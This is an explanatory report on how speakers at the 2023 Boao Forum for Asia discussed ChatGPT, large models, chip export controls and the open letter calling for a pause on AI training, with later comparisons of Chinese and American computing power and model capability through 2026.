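# The Boao Forum for Asia 2023 and its first discussions of generative AI

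## What was the 2023 Boao conference, and how did ChatGPT enter it?

The Boao Forum for Asia is a non-governmental organisation that brings officials, business executives and scholars together each year in Boao, a coastal town in the Chinese island province of Hainan. Its 2023 annual conference ran from 28 to 31 March, four months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request, came up in several panels. The speakers who discussed it included a vice minister and people from Chinese companies that were building rivals to ChatGPT. China's internet regulator published draft rules for the technology eleven days after the conference closed, so the remarks at Boao show how Chinese industry and officials spoke about it in public shortly beforehand.

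### The Forum and its standing

Three former leaders, Fidel Ramos of the Philippines, Bob Hawke of Australia and Morihiro Hosokawa of Japan, proposed an Asian economic forum in 1998. China's leadership backed the idea, according to The Diplomat's *Linking Together Asia's Digital Future* (2023), and the first meeting was held in February 2001. *Annual Boao Forum opens in Hainan* (2023), from the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, compares the Forum to the World Economic Forum in Davos, as do most foreign reports. *Boao Forum for Asia to hold conference over March 28-31* (2023), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes it as a non-profit body that promotes regional economic integration.

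The forum's stated purpose, which the law firm King & Wood Mallesons quotes, is to provide "a high-level venue for dialogue". Its panels do not make policy. A vice minister who speaks on one gives a view, perhaps a carefully prepared one, but issues no rule, and an executive's request for help there does not commit the government to anything.

The forum's "non-governmental" label needs some qualification, though. President Xi Jinping had given the keynote five times since 2013, according to a Xinhua feature in Zhengzhou Daily (2023), which describes the conference as an important diplomatic event hosted by China. Chinese speakers had good reason to stay close to the official line, at least in front of reporters.

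### The 2023 conference

The theme was "An Uncertain World: Solidarity and Cooperation for Development amid Challenges". The Boao Forum for Asia announced four groups of topics: development and inclusiveness, efficiency and security ("governance and security" in Chinese reports), the regional and the global, and the present and the future. This was the forum's first fully in-person conference since the pandemic began.

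Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote on 30 March, the third day. Bloomberg's *China Premier to Address Forum; Asia a Bright Spot* (2023) called it his first major public speech as premier. In the speech, *Following the Vision of a Community with a Shared Future for Mankind* (2023), Li presented China as a source of certainty in a turbulent world. He promised foreign companies better market access and opposed "decoupling". He named the digital and green economies as areas where Asian countries could find new growth together. He spoke of a new technological revolution but never mentioned AI.

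Bloomberg's running summary of the four days has no item on AI either. It covers debt restructuring, wind turbines, digital finance and relations between Beijing and Washington. In *Xiao-I CEO comments on China's AI development* (2023), China's state broadcaster CGTN called AI a "hot topic" at the conference. It clearly was in some of the panels, but most of the conference was about other things.

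Reported attendance varies. On the opening day, China Daily (2023) reported about 2,000 representatives from more than 50 countries and regions. The official account of the opening ceremony, which Baoding city's Foreign Affairs Office reposted as *李强出席博鳌亚洲论坛2023年年会开幕式并发表主旨演讲* (2023), gives over 1,500 people, also from more than 50. Two weeks later, Gong (2023) reported in *Science and Technology Daily* about 2,000 delegates from only about 40. None of these accounts explains the difference. The lower headcount may cover only the ceremony and the higher one the whole conference. The country counts may differ because one is based on registrations and the other on arrivals, or one may be a mistake.

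### Large models, ChatGPT and chips

Chinese speakers usually called the technology behind ChatGPT a "large model" (大模型). This is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train on broad data. Roughly, a language model in training predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and the training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After enough repetitions over enough text, one model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write code, although nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks.

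The Chinese term is loose. *人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, equates it with the English "foundation model" but notes that people disagree about the definition. Used this way, the term covers both language models and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. According to the essay, ChatGPT differed from OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 in having a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, and the developers use these judgments to build a reward signal, then tune the model towards answers that score well.

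OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without a launch event. The *Global Times* journalists Zhao and Liu (2023) report in *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪!人工智能大模型火爆全年的背后* that it had more than 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China, so people there needed workarounds such as a foreign phone number to try it. When speakers discussed ChatGPT at Boao, many in their home audience therefore knew it only by reputation.

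OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March, two weeks before the conference. On 16 March the Chinese search company Baidu presented its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, and opened it at first to invited users. China Daily (2023) reported that Baidu was among the first companies in the country to launch a possible competitor, and that Alibaba, NetEase and the speech-technology company iFlytek were working on similar models. In the week of the conference, an open letter calling for laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 was in the news.

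On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Training a large model can take thousands of such chips running for weeks. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded with a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. In March 2023 Chinese companies could still buy capable chips, but they had no assurance that the US government would keep allowing it.

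### Where AI came up in the programme

No complete official programme for 2023 has been found. The nearest substitute is *五大看点感受"中国之策"* (Jin, 2023), a preview published in Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News* on the opening day. It names about fifteen of what Jin describes as dozens of panels, roundtables and dialogues, and lists ChatGPT among fashionable topics, alongside big data, the metaverse and competition over chips.

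The other sessions have to be pieced together from accounts by journalists, organisers and the speakers' own institutions. The business outlet Yicai reported on the digital economy panel in Gao (2023), *ChatGPT-Like AI Drives Productivity&Creativity, Experts Say*. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, published a summary of the panel it ran with the Forum, *Forum on Future of IP in Virtual World at Boao Annual Conference*. Tsinghua University posted a notice about two of its professors, and the AI company Xiao-I (2023) issued a press release about its chairman. Together, these sources describe five sessions on AI or closely related topics.

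| Session | Day | Speakers on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital economy | 29 March | Chen Sijie of Yicai Media Group (chair); Shen Dou, Baidu; Wang Rui, Intel; Meng Pu, Qualcomm China; Li Zixue, ZTE; Wang Jiangping, vice minister of industry and information technology | Gao |
| A Better Life Empowered by AI | Probably 30 or 31 March | Zhu Xufeng, Tsinghua; Yuan Hui, Xiao-I | Tsinghua University; Xiao-I |
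| The next generation of the internet | Unknown | Yuan Hui, Xiao-I | Xiao-I |
| The Future of IP in the Digital Economy and A Fully Virtual World | 30 March | Liu Hua, WIPO (chair); Wang Binying, WIPO; Zhang Jianchun, Communist Party Publicity Department; Shen Changyu, China's intellectual property office; others from a court, a university and five companies | WIPO |
| Strengthening Data Security | 31 March | Alessandro Golombiewski Teixeira, Tsinghua | Tsinghua University |

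The digital economy panel shows most clearly how ChatGPT entered the conference. Jin previewed it as a discussion of regulation and of digital divides between countries, generations and classes, but the speakers spent at least part of the time on large language models, their effect on productivity and the computing power they would need. They also discussed 5G, which is part of ZTE's and Qualcomm's business, so ChatGPT did not take up the whole session. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of iFlytek, also spoke about large models that Wednesday. Cheng (2023), in *China's tech firms, govt require more cooperation*, quotes her alongside Shen Dou, but Gao does not list her, so she may have been on another panel.

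"A Better Life Empowered by AI" came closest to a session on generative AI. Jin expected it to start from the excitement over ChatGPT and move on to what AI could do for cities, transport, health care and education. Most of that agenda predated ChatGPT. In 2018 the Forum had held a session on practical uses of AI, with speakers from Microsoft, Samsung, iFlytek and Baidu, among others. The date in the table is inferred from Zhu's attendance at the conference, which was only on 30 and 31 March.

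The account of WIPO's session is the fullest of the five, with about a paragraph for each speaker. Much of it concerns patents, copyright and the metaverse, but the company speakers also raised AI. Fan Zhiyong of Huawei argued for common technical standards in AI, with patent licensing to reward the firms that contribute to them. Doranda Doo of iFlytek (very probably Du Lan under her English name) discussed the protection of data, patents and copyright connected with AI, and wanted intellectual property rules that also considered AI's ethical and safety risks. Liu Hua, who chaired, included "GPT" in her closing list of frontier technologies, after AI, blockchain and cloud computing.

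There is much less evidence for the remaining two. Xiao-I quoted Yuan as placing AI at the core of the internet's next stage, but the company had listed on Nasdaq that month and was advertising itself. Tsinghua's notice gives none of Teixeira's remarks on data security. Developers train large models on data, so AI was a related subject, but it is unknown whether anyone in that dialogue mentioned it.

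None of the sources names a 2023 session with generative AI as its subject. Jin's list is partial, so this doesn't prove there was none, but it would have been odd for every reporter to miss a panel on the most talked-about technology of the season.

A year later, the forum had a session on generative AI. Tropical Hainan's *Bo'ao Forum for Asia (BFA) Agenda Overview*, which translates the 2024 agenda, lists "AIGC Changing the World" on 27 March, and NetEase's *AI applications, challenges highlighted at 2024 Boao Forum* (2024) confirms that the panel took place. AIGC stands for AI-generated content, the common Chinese label for generative AI. The agenda also has a session on the global governance of AI, with a question about whether the world needs an agency for it like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and another on how far off the "technological singularity" is. In 2023 the organisers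 had probably settled much of the programme before they could judge how large the subject would become, although no source describes how they planned it.

### What the record consists of

The evidence for what people said at Boao is thin and mostly second-hand. It consists of short press reports, many from state media, along with the company release, the university notice, WIPO's summary and some brief video clips. CGTN's interview with Yuan Hui lasts 76 seconds. No full transcript of any of the five sessions has been found. The Forum's research institute issued a numbered briefing on the 2018 AI session, Boao Forum for Asia's *让人工智能"落地"* (2018), which gives the time, room, speakers and main points, but no similar briefing has been found for the 2023 sessions.

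Press accounts of the discussion differ in what reporters chose to include. Gao's article on the digital economy panel has ChatGPT in its headline. Xinhua's 29 March report, *博鳌亚洲论坛把脉数字经济发展* (Wei and Wang, 2023), covers the digital economy discussions and quotes two of the same speakers, Shen Dou and Wang Jiangping. It mentions AI several times but doesn't mention ChatGPT. Someone who read only the Xinhua report would think the discussion was about smart parking, telemedicine and 5G base stations.

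The speakers' exact wording is also uncertain. According to Gao, Shen predicted on 29 March that more than half of people will need to do creative work, while China Daily reports that he predicted on 30 March that more than half will be "instructors" who guide AI. These could be two separate remarks, one idea that he put differently on two days, or two English translations of much the same Chinese sentence. Without a recording there is no way to tell, so any argument that depends on a speaker's exact words is weak.

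What these reports leave out is even weaker evidence. They reduce a panel of an hour or more to three or four quotations, so someone in the room may have criticized the technology or the government's approach to it without being quoted. The reports also don't always identify the setting. China Daily quotes Du Lan, Shen Dou and the economist Justin Yifu Lin as speaking at the Forum on 30 March but names no session for any of them, so it is unclear whether they were answering one another, a moderator or a reporter.

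## What did speakers say about large models and competition with the United States?

On 29 March two Chinese executives described what their companies lacked. Cheng introduces their remarks as a way to "gain a lead in global tech competition", but the phrase is Cheng's, and neither executive mentions the United States in the quoted sentences. American competition was still part of the background, because an American company had the model that others wanted to match and the US government decided which advanced chips Chinese companies could buy.

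### Requests for a platform, data and chips

Du Lan, a senior vice-president of iFlytek, said her company urgently needed the government to help develop an "independent and controllable" base platform combining AI software with hardware. The phrase is common in Chinese industrial policy and refers to technology that no foreign supplier can cut off. iFlytek had been on a US trade blacklist since October 2019, so American companies already needed a licence to sell it American technology. Du also called China's AI and data resources fragmented and expected the government to take the lead on some computing platforms. iFlytek was building its own large model, and state-funded computing power would have made that cheaper.

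The state was already building computing capacity. Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025) describes a national programme called "East Data, West Compute", which aimed for a capacity of 300 billion billion operations a second in 2025. By Hanso's count, China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres in 2023. Du's complaint was therefore probably more about who could use the capacity, and whether enough of it was in one place, than about a lack of construction. The remarks Cheng quotes don't specify the platform's size or a rule for sharing it. A Boao panel heard a similar call for Chinese hardware and software a year later, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘needs to focus on boosting domestic AI sector to close gap*.

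Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of Baidu, said that data did not flow freely between companies and that chips might become hard to get. Almost every technology firm was now investing in ChatGPT-style AI, he said, but "what if one day local companies, especially smaller businesses, cannot buy chips?" The warning was reasonable, but a shortage would also have sent customers to Baidu's cloud business, which Shen ran, because companies that can't buy chips have to rent time on someone else's.

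Wang Rui, a senior vice-president of the American chipmaker Intel, was more optimistic. Gao reports that Wang expected the computing demand from ChatGPT and similar technology to grow exponentially. Wang also expected more computing power to widen people's imagination, and their new ideas to require still more computing power, connectivity and storage. Wang said that Intel, which sells processors, saw only opportunities. Gao gives no growth rate, so Wang may have used "exponentially" to mean just "very fast". Gao reports no comment from Wang on the export controls, which applied to American chipmakers.

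None of the three is on record as giving any data. The reporters added the figures that appear in the articles. Cheng cites a government think tank's estimate that China's digital economy reached 50 trillion yuan in 2022, but that estimate covers far more than AI and does not show whether companies were short of chips.

### How chips, data and computing power limit training

A common approximation for the work needed to train a language model is

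C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The time this takes is roughly

T = C ÷ (n × p × u)

where n is the number of chips, p is each chip's top speed and u is the share of that speed which the developers achieve in practice.

Training OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's A100, the chip at the centre of the first export controls, can do 312 trillion operations a second. A thousand A100s running at 40% of that speed would finish the training in about a month, while a hundred would need most of a year. GPT-3 was already old by the time of the conference, and its successors needed much more computation.

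Computing power depends on the connections between chips as well as their number. Training takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 2.8 trillion bytes for GPT-3, and the larger version of the A100 holds 80 billion. Developers therefore have to split the model across at least dozens of chips, which must exchange results at every step. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle and u falls. This is why it mattered that the version Nvidia designed for China exchanged data more slowly. A thousand chips scattered over twenty data centres are also far less useful for training than a thousand in one building with fast connections, so Du's complaint about fragmentation has some technical basis.

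Data is a separate limit from chips. Extra chips can process the same text again, but the model learns less from each repetition. *China's Research and Development in Artificial Intelligence* (Shan and Chua, 2023), a brief from the National University of Singapore published five weeks after the conference, lists a lack of high-quality Chinese text among the country's main handicaps, along with a shortage of top talent and the American restrictions on chips. Shen was talking more specifically about data that existed but stayed inside the companies that had collected it, which is a problem of law and commercial interest as much as of supply.

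The export controls made Shen's question about chips a practical one. Nvidia's Chinese version was legal only because it fell below one of the controls' thresholds, which the US government could change at any time. It did so on 17 October 2023, less than seven months after Shen spoke, and the new rules covered the chips that Nvidia had designed for China. A large company with cash could stock up before such a change, but most small ones could not, so Shen had reason to single out smaller businesses.

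### Who applies AI better?

Yuan Hui, the chairman of Xiao-I, told the broadcaster CGTN that AI had a different focus in China than in the United States, and that China was leading in application. Xiao-I sells applied AI, such as software for call centres, so Yuan was praising his own part of the industry. In the company's press release, he mentions the same inputs as Du and Shen but treats them as grounds for optimism, saying that a new integration of chips, bandwidth, computing power and data would bring "a golden decade for AI". The release doesn't quote him on where the chips would come from.

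Carl Fey, a professor at BI Norwegian Business School and the only one of these speakers with no obvious product to sell, gave nearly the opposite view. According to Cheng, he found Chinese companies "more vibrant" in their development strategies and technological environment but thought the United States was better at applying technologies in more areas. Fey also said that cooperation had been curbed in recent years, without saying by whom, and that globalisation would produce winners.

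Yuan and Fey may disagree less than it seems, since Yuan was talking about AI, while Fey seems to have meant technology in general. Yuan's claim was about which country leads, and Fey's was about how widely each country uses the technology it has. A country can have the best payment apps and delivery services while its factories and hospitals lag. Zhu Min, vice-chairman of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, told China Daily that digitalisation in Chinese manufacturing was far from sufficient, which supports Fey. Shan and Chua support Yuan, judging China strong in applying AI, with many successful consumer products, but relatively weak in basic research. They also rank it first in the number of AI papers and patent applications, but these measure research activity rather than use.

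Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence and care more about using AI as a tool, which fits Yuan's remark about a different focus. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. Revenue is a poor measure of use, though, when so many services are free or very cheap.

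### Forecasts about work

In Gao's account, Shen argued that every technological revolution brings a fear of machines replacing labour, but that generative AI can bring out new talents. He expected it to raise productivity by turning what a person wants into instructions that a machine can carry out. China Daily reported that he predicted new occupations. His forecast appears in two versions. In one, more than half of people will do creative work, and in the other, more than half will be "instructors" of AI. These are different claims, because guiding an AI need not be creative. For example, someone who checks a model's insurance letters all day is an instructor in Shen's sense, but the work may be duller than writing the letters.

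Neither report gives a date, a country or a method for the 50% figure, and without a date or a definition of creative work, nobody can show that the forecast was wrong. It is best read as reassurance from a company that had launched a chatbot two weeks earlier. Shen also advised other companies to act soon instead of thinking too much, though he added that they should work out their own advantages and how AI could amplify them.

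Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University and a former chief economist of the World Bank, conceded more than Shen, who expected new occupations to appear. Lin said that people should embrace technological change instead of worrying about it, and that it might mean fewer jobs but more opportunity to enjoy life. For that to be good news, people without jobs would need an income, either from the state or from a share in the profits. In the one quotation that China Daily prints, Lin doesn't address this or give evidence about how many jobs might go, though he may well have said more in the room.

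### The worry about chips in late 2026

More than three years later, chips are still the scarce input for Chinese AI, and the best-documented example is a data centre in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarises a study that Epoch AI published on 6 November. The researchers used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building, and estimated the electricity going to the computers from the heat those units could remove. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together match roughly 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

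That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, dates the land clearing to October 2023, after the Boao remarks, and the first working building to June 2025.

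Comparing single sites somewhat exaggerates the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. That is a ratio of about one to seven, compared with one to fourteen for single sites. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

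Buildings and electricity seem to be less of a problem. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China's data centres of all kinds have over 24 gigawatts of power capacity, against 56 in the United States. That is over 40% of the American capacity, but China has only about a seventh of the AI computing power. Chips probably account for most of that difference. In September Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also much faster, so Huawei's would provide less than 4% as much computing power in total. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. On that evidence, China doesn't yet have the "independent and controllable" hardware that Du wanted.

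American policy can still change China's supply of AI computing power more than Huawei can. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

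Running a finished model, called inference, is a different matter. In early December the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, and said this system already handles substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour sample. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, and answers typically began after 277 milliseconds and continued at about 138 tokens a second. Those speeds are good, but the system had already stored results for 97.2% of the input from earlier requests, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) in 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*). The chips therefore had to process fewer than 3,000 new tokens per request on average.

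Inference suits weaker chips because the model no longer changes, so engineers can tune their code to one kind of hardware. Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute told *Science and Technology Daily* that moving inference to Chinese chips could free more powerful ones for developing the next models. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the preference for American chips partly to the buggy and poorly documented software for Chinese ones, and adds that developers can train on Chinese chips at extra cost. The delivery company Meituan is among those that claim to have done so, with a trillion-parameter model trained on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham examines this claim and others in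 *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

The smaller businesses in Shen's question can rent a model for very little if they don't need their own. DeepSeek charges 28 US cents per million tokens of output for V4-Flash, according to Fortune (2026). Businesses that want to buy chips are competing with much larger customers. ByteDance has booked half of the Ascend 950 production line, and Alibaba and Tencent are each taking hundreds of thousands of units, according to a Reuters report cited in China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*.

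## How did Chinese speakers answer the call to pause AI training?

An open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their strongest models for at least six months became public on 29 March, the second day of the conference. The next day Du Lan of iFlytek rejected the idea at Boao, and the founder of a Chinese security company dismissed it on social media. Other Chinese experts signed the letter, and within a week a state newspaper had supported a pause.

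### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all laboratories to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

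The signatories wanted a pause mainly because laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They worried about machine-made propaganda, job losses, and nonhuman minds that might one day replace people. In their view, developers should build powerful systems only once confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

The request was narrower than much of the reaction to it suggests, as the signatories did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, says the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". As far as anyone knew, no Chinese company was in that pool, so on a literal reading iFlytek could have continued all its work.

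### Du Lan at Boao, Zhou Hongyi on Weibo

Du told the Forum on 30 March that her side did not want GPT-4-related technology to stop or slow down. China Daily quotes her as saying that once technology advances, "there is no way to stop or reverse it". She also called it a double-edged sword and wanted more work on AI that is safe, controllable and good for people. Du had just asked for a state-backed computing platform and had an obvious commercial interest in continuing, but the safety work she wanted is close to what the signatories wanted laboratories to do during the pause.

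Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Group, wrote about the issue the same day on the social network Weibo, rather than in a speech at Boao. Zhou argued that not developing the technology was the greatest danger to security, because the technology would greatly raise productivity and make countries more competitive. He wrote that Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early to worry about the risks. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023) gives the same account.

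Two other reports make the post look stranger. Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI* reports that Zhou predicted some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would develop consciousness and might even evolve into a new species. He added that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems this would raise. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) reports that Zhou, whose own company was working on a large model at the time, said AI's evolution no longer depends on any individual's will.

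Du argued that nobody can stop the technology. Zhou agreed, but added that a country that is behind need not worry yet. These two arguments don't fit together well, because if nobody will be able to stop the technology later, the early years are the best time to prepare for it.

### Is a pause impossible?

Du confuses reversing a technology with delaying its next step. Nobody could make engineers forget how to build GPT-4, but the signatories only wanted a few companies to delay larger training runs. The organisers' precedent was genetic engineering, where scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) over safety fears, then met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed rules for continuing the work.

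The signatories also named human germline modification, meaning changes to genes that children inherit, as a technology on which society had "hit pause". That restraint made such work rare and risky but didn't stop everyone. In China, the researcher He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 despite wide agreement against it, and a court in Shenzhen jailed him the following year.

Competition between companies is a bigger obstacle to a pause than anything in the technology. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, said that a moratorium could not realistically be carried out without governments, and that their involvement would set a terrible precedent. Kahn (2023) reports this objection in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* and points out that the letter does not define "more powerful" or specify how anyone would verify a pause.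 Governments could have enforced one to some extent by restricting the supply of chips, as the American export controls already did.

The organisers later suggested defining power by the amount of computation in a training run. Computation can be measured, but a limit based on it would become looser as training methods improved. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is about 1.5 × 10²⁵, although it labels that figure speculative. Qwen3-Max scores about 145 on Epoch AI's index of model capability, against 126 for the original GPT-4. If the estimate is right, a limit set at the computation used for GPT-4 would have allowed a much more capable model.

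No general pause followed. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) complained that the leading developers were committed mainly to speed and their own competitive advantage. Du was right that they wouldn't pause, but their refusal doesn't show that they were unable to.

### Is it too early to worry when you are behind?

Zhou's argument works only if China is well behind and the risks depend on China's own progress. The second assumption is weaker. People in China would not be safe from a dangerous American model just because Chinese companies couldn't build one. If GPT-8 might really become a new species, as Zhou predicted, his two-year gap offered no protection. Weaker models can also do harm, for example by producing convincing false information.

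By his figures, China had a reason to welcome the letter, because the gap would probably have narrowed if American companies had paused for six months while Chinese ones kept working below GPT-4's level. The organisers told people who feared this that six months was too short for others to catch up, which is consistent with a two-year gap. Zhou wrote that a moratorium wouldn't hinder China's models, so he was calling the letter irrelevant to China as much as opposing it.

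He was also too pessimistic about the gap, at least by Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. To measure the gap on a given day, the researchers take the best Chinese score and count back to when the leading American model last scored at or below that level. They treat scores within one point as equal. By this method, a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. GPT-4's score has an uncertainty range of about 119 to 130, so this date could easily be off by some months. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and was never shorter than four.

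Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. A Mozilla report, covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also puts the Chinese models four months behind.

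*How far behind are open models* (2026) estimates the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and four to six months on public ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because public questions can end up in training data and companies have a reason to tune their models for them.

The newest Chinese models have narrowed the gap, though perhaps by less than the headlines suggest. The Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought it could cut the American lead to "weeks". K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the level of one proprietary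 American model within 93 days but still trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record, but a percentage of a test score can't be converted into months. Together, the estimates suggest a lag of between three and ten months. They cover only released models, so the gap could be wider if American laboratories are holding back stronger ones.

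Zhou's reason for not worrying therefore no longer holds. By his own reasoning, he should have started worrying when Chinese models reached GPT-4's level, probably in 2024. In November of that year, he said that the gap with the United States was narrower than most people thought and that Chinese companies lagged mainly in computing power. In *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path*, Zheng (2024) reports that Zhou now wanted most of these companies to build specialised models, but includes no comment from him about risk.

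### Chinese supporters of a pause

Several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong signed the letter, for different reasons. In the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, a signatory named Zhang hoped for a better system to coordinate language model development across big companies, but didn't agree with everything in the letter. Another expert, Cai, thought there were only "a couple of years" left before AI outgrew human imagination. Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong had a more practical concern. His university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy on homework and assessment.

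Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explained why he signed the call for a pause in an interview with Shanghai's *Wenhui Bao* in May 2023. He said companies were all building large models, but few talked about how to prevent the risks. He thought they were experimenting too early and too aggressively, and that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He thought a six-month pause would be better than no preparation, but didn't expect it to be long enough.

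Zeng's view of the technology was almost the opposite of Zhou's. He described current AI as information processing that only looks intelligent, with no real understanding. He worried that people would use it to replace human decision-makers even though it cannot bear responsibility, and that fake text, sound and pictures would destroy trust. Neither danger requires a conscious machine or a model stronger than GPT-4, so his case for acting early does not depend on how far behind China was. For the same reason, a pause on only stronger models would be an incomplete remedy.

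Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University was more relaxed in the same newspaper. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars reached the mass market, he said, and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. He admitted that AI was moving unusually fast but thought governments were responding in reasonable time. His comparison works best for harms that people can notice and correct afterwards, and the signatories doubted that people could do this with systems beyond human control.

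State media published differing views on a pause. China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), an opinion piece of 3 April, called a suspension the only way to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. To illustrate it, the editors reused the picture from their report on Du and Zhou, with a caption saying that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause.

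Chinese scientists have signed at least one later appeal, the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023. Its signatories include Zeng and Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but does not call for a halt to any work. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute counts 134,015 signatures, but that total does not show how many came from China.

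### A survey of 566 people

Zeng's centre and a partner organisation also ran an anonymous online survey on the letter. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) gives results as of 4 April from 566 people across most of China's provinces. The headcounts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Answer | Share | People |
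|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all large-model research for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not reported | 6.88% | 39 |

A third of the respondents wanted some kind of pause, and 60% either opposed one or thought it wouldn't work. Some sceptics gave Du's reason, that a real stop is impossible, and some called the letter a show. But 90.81% of all respondents supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, including 82.66% of those who opposed the pause.

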